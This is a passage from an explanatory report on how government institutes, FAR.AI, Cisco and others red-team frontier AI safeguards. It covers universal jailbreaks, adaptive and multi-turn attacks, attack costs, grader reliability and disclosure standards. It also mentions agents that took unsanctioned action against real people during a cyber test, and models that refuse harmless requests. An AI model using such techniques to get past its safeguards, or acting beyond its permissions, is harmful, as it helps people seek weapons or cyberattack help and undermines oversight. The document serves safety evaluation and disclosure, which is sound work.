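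### Why an expert's hours are not a novice's

The institute's figures measure the working time a specialist needs to find an attack that works on most of the requests in a test. Davies called this a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The specialists have had years of practice and can draw on attacks that worked before. In some tests they also had inside information about the safeguards. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but does not estimate how much longer.

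The hours spent finding a new attack roughly indicate how long the first capable person would need to find one. Copying an existing attack is much faster. The expert did it in 10 minutes because they did not have to invent anything.

The comparison of the two systems measures how long it took until the model complied with most of the requests. UK AISI cautions that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it, so the comparison also does not show how much harm the answers could do. To estimate risk in the way Clymer and colleagues describe, a developer would need to know whether the answers are accurate and whether a novice could use them, as well as the delay.

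Account bans could delay attackers further. Towards the end of UK AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, testers who developed a universal attack set off many moderation flags in doing so. OpenAI expects that such flags would lead it to notice a malicious user and eventually ban the account. Clymer and colleagues would count this as extra time for the attacker. The institute's chapter on safeguards does not describe such an adjustment, so the times it reports may understate the delay for an attacker who works alone on an ordinary account.

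The institute sees some value even in temporary delays. Developing a model with a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so attackers will probably gain access to an unprotected model eventually. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give others time to prepare, for example by using the same models for defence.

### What the companies changed

Government testers examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them and used others to improve what its filters detect. One universal jailbreak revealed a whole class of weaknesses, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of blocking only that attack. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak,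 which Anthropic was still using to improve its filters when it published the account.

The redesign is the strongest sign that this testing made a difference, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a system over a trivial flaw. Anthropic did not say which redesign it meant. It may have meant the exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together and would fit the description. The account also omits whether the testers broke the new design and, if so, how long it took.

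UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed the configuration of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters. The testers then attacked the improved system, and the cycle repeated. Anthropic's experiment on rapid repairs had not included this retesting. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques.

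CAISI's best-documented result from 2025 comes from a July test of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The complete attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI was testing how well users were protected from attackers, so the result does not show how well OpenAI stops its own users from getting harmful help.

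The length of a test can greatly affect its conclusions. CAISI at first believed that other protections made the two flaws impossible to exploit, and it found a way around those protections only after further analysis. With a slightly earlier deadline, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI's most serious published result of 2026 concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when it came out in July. As of late November, the institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, included no post on this test, so the public account is a paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

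Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked it again. Its testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. In every round up to the model's launch, they found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and they often needed only hours to develop one. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. On public tests of offensive hacking, the model appeared as capable with the jailbreaks as without them.

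OpenAI had concentrated on preventing jailbreaks that work across many requests, as UK AISI's did. It worries less about narrow jailbreaks. It reasons that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will make slow progress.

The result also contrasts with OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time (computing on AI chips). With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, while the safeguards were active. After OpenAI made repairs, the model solved none with that jailbreak. UK AISI's attacks seem to have been stronger, though OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for them to allow a direct comparison. The drop from 10% to zero applies to one known attack, and the institute kept finding new ones.

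By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI promised more testing of the same model, but the system card contains no test results for the final repairs. Those repairs probably did not prevent universal jailbreaks, because the earlier rounds also served as retests of earlier repairs, and each ended with another universal jailbreak.

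OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds, testers, hours or jailbreaks, and the paragraph covers only cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because UK AISI had unusually detailed feedback and could build on what it had learned in earlier rounds. Its finding shows that specialists with inside information could defeat the safeguards quickly, but not how long other attackers would need.

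The institute had tested Claude Fable 5 a month earlier, but under different conditions, and it had cautioned against such comparisons. In that test, the testers soon got answers to single questions but struggled with longer tasks, which suggests that Fable 5 was harder to break. On 30 June Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it defines the term strictly. Under the definition in the institute's Trends Report, an attack need only work across a range of malicious requests, and the single-question jailbreak might have qualified.

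These results also do not show whether safeguards got weaker after 2025. The seven hours were for biological requests, while the "hours" of 2026 were for cyberattacks, where developers have to allow far more legitimate work. Davies described 10-minute jailbreaks outside biology but did not say whether those requests included hacking. If they did, a few hours would be an improvement.

### Models released since the summer

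In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute seems to have published no jailbreak test of any model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The research posts it attributes to its Red Team, up to 23 November 2026, include none, and there is no second edition of the Trends Report. In September the team published tests of GPT-6 Astra, but these examined whether the model carries out attacks that nobody asked for, rather than whether users can make it help with attacks they want.

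The public figures on Astra's safeguards come from OpenAI. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is significantly more robust.

The improvement may be real, but it does not show how well Astra resists new attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol also did well against attacks that OpenAI already knew, and UK AISI bypassed its safeguards by developing new ones. A reader would need to know how long the same team took to develop attacks that worked against Astra.

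### Who publishes the results

UK AISI's testers are highly skilled, and neither institute profits from model sales, so their findings are some of the best evidence available on safeguards. But outsiders mostly learn about these findings from AI companies, as the results below show.

| Period | System | Requests | UK AISI's result | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Two unnamed systems, released six months apart | Biological misuse | Universal jailbreaks in about 10 minutes and in over 7 hours | UK AISI |
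| May–August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Biological misuse | More than a dozen reports; universal attacks became harder to find | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | Single answers within hours, parts of longer tasks about two days later | Anthropic |
| Up to July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI |

UK AISI published the results for the unnamed systems itself, while developers published the results for their named models. In September 2025, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directed readers to the two companies' posts for the findings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did the same (NIST, 2025).

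A company that can check what is published will probably share more with the testers, and it can withhold jailbreak details that would help attackers. But this arrangement also lets the company choose the emphasis. OpenAI opens its GPT-5.6 system card with the six things it considers most important to know, including that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. It mentions only much later that UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round.

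Favourable verdicts need the same caution. The public learned of CAISI's praise for Fable 5's filters from Anthropic, which did not say how long the researchers had tested, what they had tried or whether anything had got through. A bypass led the government to restrict the model, and readers have no record from CAISI to help them judge how serious it was.

After that episode, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, provide significant computing power for their research, and share the safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak so that officials can test them. These commitments should help with both access and time. Anthropic also promised expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but it did not explain who decides which models qualify.

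Giving testers deep access also creates risks. UK AISI sometimes has a company's filters switched off for capability tests. In one such test, it also deliberately gave the model internet access, and OpenAI later listed the test among the incidents in which its models reached the public internet with reduced safeguards. UK AISI has also disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described how it was making its test environment more secure. Such incidents could make companies more hesitant to hand over unprotected models.

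### When an institute publishes nothing

Readers often learn that an institute tested a model but not what the institute found. The testers may have found nothing serious, or found a problem the company had not yet fixed. They may also have run out of time, or tested only the model's abilities and not its safeguards.

When no result is published, earlier results suggest that the testers probably did find a jailbreak. Up to 2025, UK AISI's red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The institute has tested more than 30 systems but does not say how many of those tests covered safeguards. If 30 did, the rule of three would put the share of similar systems that the team fails to break below about 10%. Newer safeguards may be stronger, however, and Fable 5 may already have been an exception.

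Silence about a model's test results may also be weak evidence about how strong its safeguards are, depending on who decides what to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that results are published for 60% of models with strong safeguards and 40% of models with weak ones. Silence would then be 1.5 times as likely for a model with weak safeguards, and someone who had thought weak and strong safeguards equally likely should raise the probability of weak ones to 60%. If the decision to publish doesn't depend on the result, silence should not change the estimate.

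Nobody outside the institutes and the companies knows the real percentages. OpenAI published UK AISI's unflattering finding on GPT-5.6 Sol, so companies don't hide every bad result. The institutes could remove most of the guesswork by committing before each test to publish its dates, the access and effort involved, and whether the testers found a universal jailbreak. Publishing these details would not show an attacker how to reproduce the jailbreak.

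## Independent tests across companies

Readers can't rank companies' models by the results so far, because each developer or institute chose its own requests, attackers and definition of success. A few outside organisations have run the same attacks against several companies' models. Whether their scores are comparable depends on what each test holds constant.

### When two success rates can be compared

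Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that people often draw conclusions from attack success rates that the rates don't support. They find that published jailbreak comparisons often make mistakes similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

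They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model. A threat model specifies what counts as a harmful response, which harmful requests the attackers care about, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and information. Two success rates support a conclusion about which system is safer if the probabilities they estimate are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and the test measures both accurately ("measurement validity").

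Success rates from different testers may not be comparable if the testers count attempts differently. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, independently of earlier tries. A tester who tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 5%. A tester who tries it 50 times per request, and counts the request as answered if any try works, will report about 92% for the same attack on the same model.

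The scoring can fail because a grader applies the definition of harm badly or because the definition itself is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that rule perfectly and learn nothing about safety. Larger samples and error bars don't solve either problem, because they only deal with chance variation.

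### Four models and the same attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* comes closer to meeting these conditions than a comparison of system cards does. In June and July 2026, the organisation tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' APIs. It used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half stated a harmful aim more plainly.

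FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. To save money, FAR.AI first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it worked on fewer than half. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests under the same rule, then on the full 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

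| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Reported cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the two methods mostly succeeded on the same combinations of domain and model. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations involving Grok or Gemini, so a low-effort random search seems to be a good way to find where a weak model is weakest.

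The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports totals of 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many of them share components, so the number of separate weaknesses is probably much smaller. A developer might be able to block many of these jailbreaks with one fix.

Earlier models from the same companies showed a similar pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten that were universal in biology. None were universal in biology on Grok 4.5, but it did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

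Biology was also the exception for Gemini, as random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain. One likely reason is that Gemini's service blocks most biological requests before the model begins to answer. In a separate run without jailbreaks, it blocked at least 97% of them at that stage, but no more than 3% of requests in any other domain. Grok's service blocked over 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and under 10% elsewhere. Both companies therefore seem to have built a filter for biology and done less for other domains. Early blocking can't fully explain a strong result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked hardly any chemical requests at that stage and the model still resisted jailbreaks in chemistry.

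Fable 5's service blocked every request in that run. FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score as well as one that refused only harmful requests. A customer who wants both safety and usefulness would also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

The reported $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. However, an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and gains little from ten variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also modelled someone who tries attacks one at a time, in random order, and stops at the first universal one. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half work, and runs the survivors on 103 requests to confirm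 them. The expected cost is

price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried × redundancy

If a share s of the attacks pass the quick screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s requests per attack. The number of attacks tried is the size of the pool divided by the expected number of successes in it, so with a pool of 1,000 attacks and 20 expected successes, the attacker tries 50. The redundancy factor is 1 when the working attacks are unrelated and rises as they share more components.

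If no attacks succeeded against a model, the formula would divide by a number close to zero and the cost would have no limit. FAR.AI uses about three successes instead because, by the rule of three, a test would rarely find none if the expected number were higher. An attacker would then have to try about 330 of the 1,000 random attacks on average before one worked.

The resulting $14,200 is a lower limit on an attacker's average cost, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. A lucky attacker could spend much less. If three in every 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding at least one that worked among the first 100.

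The lower bound also looks too high for an attacker who uses the quick screen. FAR.AI published costs for a second attacker, who skips the screen and runs the full test on every attack. The ranges below cover the four domains in which Grok and Gemini failed.

| Model | With the quick screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
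| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Screening makes Gemini six to eleven times cheaper to break but leaves the floor unchanged. This suggests FAR.AI calculated the floor as if the attacker ran the full test on nearly every attack. If almost all attacks on Fable 5 failed the quick screen, which seems likely, the published formula would give a floor of roughly $1,100 (the writer's calculation). To claim a gap of more than a hundredfold, FAR.AI compares its high floor with Grok's simple average. Without the screen, the floor is only 15 to 20 times Grok's cost.

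The counts are better evidence of a large gap than the dollar figures. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks puts the share that work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about 0.3%, compared with 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. For the 500 expert-guided attacks, the share is below 0.6%, compared with 77% for Grok. That is more than a hundredfold difference, but one person chose those attacks and they are far from independent. The true gap may be larger, since a lower bound doesn't show how much harder the strongest models are to break.

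FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. According to the technical report, no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, and most of the random attacks were universal in only one domain. The post also gives a cost of $24 for the cyber domain on Grok, which is a simple average. The modelled attacker would pay $206, more than in any other domain where Grok failed.

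These figures exclude the attacker's time and the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI says they measure relative difficulty, not market prices. In Clymer and colleagues' risk model, a novice can spend up to $30,000, which would cover even the $14,200 floor. The novice's main obstacle would be the lack of FAR.AI's software and experience, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how much delay this causes.

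### How reliable the grading is

FAR.AI had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful details. The grader did not check whether those details were correct.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team, none of them specialists in weapons or biology, labelled 600 answers by hand to test this system. The automatic grader agreed with them on 89% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Those are the rates after a second review, which could only lower the error rates because it covered only the answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. Before that review, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

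Because the grader misses some harmful answers, the 75% threshold is much stricter in practice. If it misses 23.6% of them at random, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The grader missed a third of harmful answers in biology, so an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually not count as universal. The grader probably misses fewer answers from very effective attacks, and ten attacks passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, but the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are still less reassuring than they appear.

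FAR.AI argues that missed answers don't affect the ranking because the grader's error rates were similar across models. It could show this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the grader missed 25% and 23% of the harmful answers. The second review found no harmful answers among the 100 sampled from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody knows what share the grader would miss from the companies that did best. It would have to miss nearly all of their harmful answers to reverse a result of hundreds against none, which is hard to believe.

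The leaderboard does well on Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparability. All four models faced the same requests and attacks, and the same rule for which attacks counted as universal applied to each. Some settings differed. In the first round, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at their highest. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this should have favoured Gemini and Grok, the two that lost.

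The companies might also disagree with FAR.AI about what is harmful, particularly in chemistry and explosives, where the outside specialists' ratings were mixed. FAR.AI asked the four models to classify each request. In all but one of the 1,440 combinations of model and request, the model either rated the request harmful or blocked the question. This suggests that the companies share FAR.AI's concept of harm, but the evidence is weak for Fable 5 because FAR.AI counted blocked questions as "harmful" ratings.

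The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than "most secure", FAR.AI's term for the top of its ranking. It estimates the chance that an attack drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool is universal, and real attackers don't choose their attacks that way. The test also doesn't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, since both scored zero.

### Attacks that learn from the target

FAR.AI left out all adaptive searches, which repeatedly try an attack on a model and adjust it based on the result. Some of its attacks send a follow-up message, but the wording is fixed in advance. Adaptive searches cost much more, and FAR.AI could not afford to run them for so many attacks and requests. It acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the top-ranked models.

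This helps explain how FAR.AI could find no successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, who adapted their attacks to feedback from the filters, had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. FAR.AI's result implies that at most a fraction of a percent of the attacks in its own pool would succeed, and the institute's attacks may not have been in that pool.

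Cisco's *Proprietary problems* illustrates how much a ranking can change when the attacker reacts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker built on earlier replies. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2% of single messages and 11% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, at about 8%, despite a relatively high rate for single messages.

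The Amazon results are odd because extra turns alone should not lower the success rate. An attacker with several turns could open with the single message that works best. Cisco probably used different requests, attacks or scoring in its two tests. If so, part of the difference between a company's two scores may come from the change of test, so its rank within either test is more informative than that difference.

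Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by 45 percentage points. A result for "Grok" therefore means little without the settings. FAR.AI reported the settings it used, but customers who run the same models with less reasoning may have weaker protection.

Covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, apparently got further with simpler methods. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok first refused the testers, then gave them information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests across two scenarios, so its findings don't contradict FAR.AI's null results on universal jailbreaks. They do suggest that someone with one particular plan may not need a universal jailbreak, even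 for models from the companies that performed best.

### Benchmarks of the drop under attack

MLCommons, an association that develops shared benchmarks for the AI industry, measures how much safety a system loses when someone attacks it. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes draft version 0.5 of the method. Testers give a system a set of hazardous requests, first as written and then with public jailbreaks applied, and grade both sets of answers with the same evaluator. The "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe answers before the attacks minus the share afterwards.

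The requests cover a wider range of harm than FAR.AI's, including violent crime, hate and privacy as well as weapons. MLCommons tuned the graders of its original safety benchmark to avoid passing harmful answers as safe, even if that meant more false alarms. FAR.AI's grader errs in the other direction, so the two organizations' success rates can't be compared.

Using the same requests and evaluator before and after the attacks makes the comparison sound for a single system, but the gap between the two results is less suitable for ranking systems. Suppose one model answers 99% of requests safely before the attacks and 85% afterwards, while another goes from 60% to 55%. The second has the smaller gap (5 points, not 14) but is much more dangerous in both conditions. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting grades for both conditions next to the gap.

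Version 0.5 covered only open-weight models and kept their names secret, following MLCommons' policy for benchmarks in development. Customers couldn't use it to choose a supplier, though it could help a developer test a repair. MLCommons deferred broader, more reliable grading to version 1.0, which it planned for early 2026.

### How quickly a ranking ages

Other rankings partly match FAR.AI's. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, reports that Fable 5 entered F5's index at the top in August and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7, third. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards between the two versions, or the newer model may only have got better at resisting the attacks in F5's test.

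FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard whenever a major model comes out, and to add new attacks as methods improve. Before publication, it gave the companies an unredacted report so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Sharing the report helps safety but makes the next edition harder to interpret, since a company could block these particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. To detect this, FAR.AI would need to include attacks the companies have never seen.

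Gray Swan, the company that ran Anthropic's cyber competition, has since launched a broader comparison, a tracker that includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Many of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure other behavior, such as cheating on tasks or obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document. Google's newest models did best at resisting hidden instructions. This doesn't show that they have overcome Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems with misuse, because the user in that test is the victim, not the attacker.

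### A minimum standard and its author

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the types tested can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose this bar because several developers' defences already meet it. It recommends filtering inputs and outputs separately and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

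The standard is more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for certifying strong ones, as FAR.AI stresses. Failing shows that a model can be broken with methods that competitors already stop, but an adaptive attack may still break a model that passes, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. A government could reasonably require a model to meet the standard before buying it, provided that officials don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

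Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said the results should not count as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company tests extensively and uses several layers of protection. His objection is partly fair, since FAR.AI did not measure whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors' models. SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

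FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does not sell a competing model, but it does red-teaming work for leading AI companies. Its technical report doesn't name those clients, so readers can't tell whether any of the four ranked companies pays it. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, also campaigns for outside regulation and, in Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), for better ways to report jailbreaks. These interests don't clearly favour any one company. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted report and check the attacks themselves. Other readers have to rely on what FAR.AI or those groups report.

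## What companies' reports disclose and omit

FAR.AI ranked only four models. For most others, readers depend on what the developer publishes, and several research groups have checked what developers leave out. Most of these groups studied tests of dangerous abilities rather than attacks on safeguards. The details they looked for matter for both, because a low score is hard to interpret if readers don't know which safeguards were on during the test.

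### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues, all at FAR.AI, argue that developers should publish two sets of safety results for each model. Pre-mitigation results come from testing a version of the model that refuses nothing. They estimate how much harm people could do if they bypassed the safeguards, stole the weights, or used the company's own fine-tuning service to train the refusals away. Post-mitigation results come from testing the model with its refusal training and filters, and estimate the harm people could do with the released product.

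| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often helps | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe behind an API, if the developer protects the weights and restricts fine-tuning |
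| Dangerous ability found | Often helps | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

If a developer publishes only a high refusal rate, readers can't tell whether its model is harmless or would be dangerous without its safeguards. They need to know because theft of the weights would matter far more for a dangerous model. If a developer publishes only a low capability score, its safeguards may barely work, which will become a problem when it builds a more capable model.

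Under this scheme, a dangerous model that refuses every plainly worded request would count as possibly safe behind an API, even if someone could jailbreak it in ten minutes. Refusing such requests is much easier than resisting a jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues recommend separate tests of how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and for a dangerous model those tests seem more important than the refusal rate.

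The researchers tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused to answer. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with dangerous requests |
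|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might have been safe behind an API, and the other two might have been safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the four had a dangerous ability. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the limit, and the researchers chose both limits only as illustrations. The refusal figures are also rough, since a model that complied with five of 39 requests could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%.

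Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what six companies had published about their models, mostly from 2024. Only OpenAI had reported both kinds of result in detail.

| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores and methods | Yes, with scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | No |
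| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief test covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Meta published one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reporting no meaningful benefit to malicious users. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some models as having no guardrails, although they still refused requests. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" version refused. Google's omission mattered because customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked and so could easily remove the safeguards.

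Companies have published more since then, but their tests with and without safeguards don't always use the same tasks. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards on Firefox exploits, but it tested Fable 5's safeguards on a set of short cyber tasks. Because the tasks differ, readers can't subtract one success rate from the other to find how much the safeguards contribute. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with the safeguards on and off.

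Bowen and colleagues want both kinds of evidence so that companies and governments can plan for stronger models, but they accept that one kind may be enough for a single safety case. A developer could argue, for example, that if the unprotected model can't help with a weapon, the quality of the refusals makes no difference to the release decision. Bowen and colleagues also concede that building an unprotected version just for testing creates another dangerous model to guard.

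Testing a model without its safeguards does not always show the most it can do. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. The training that removes refusals may have damaged the model's abilities, so a developer should publish both scores and treat the higher one as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### A checklist for capability tests

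McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints like these into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. On each criterion, a report earns one point if it includes everything required, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and otherwise nothing.

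One criterion requires the developer to state which safeguards were active during each test and whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the developer must also describe how hard they tried, for instance in hours, or explain why they didn't try. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a good answer, in which an internal red team spends 240 hours over six weeks developing ways past the safeguards. The testers then spend another 12 hours on one test because the model kept refusing its questions. With this information, a reader can judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because safeguards blocked it and the testers barely tried to get past them.

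Under another criterion, which covers elicitation more broadly, developers should list the prompts, tools and any extra training they used, and the limits on time and answer length. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that better tools or prompting can raise a model's score as much as making the model significantly larger.

Developers must also report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and highest scores to be the most useful in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than typical performance. Two or three runs may easily fail to produce such an answer.

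The developer should also explain what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided this before the test. In another invented example, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against an expert-level ability. A higher score would be weak evidence for the ability and would lead to more testing. Without such a rule, a developer can explain away any result after seeing it. Other criteria cover how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

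Some of these details, such as methods of getting past safeguards, could help attackers. A developer may leave them out of the public report if it states that it has given them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them for the report. This rule resolves most of the conflict between openness and security, but its value depends on what the outside party confirms. Confirmation that the testing was competent is worth much more than confirmation that the party received a file. For a sample test question, the developer can instead black out the name of a pathogen and leave the rest readable.

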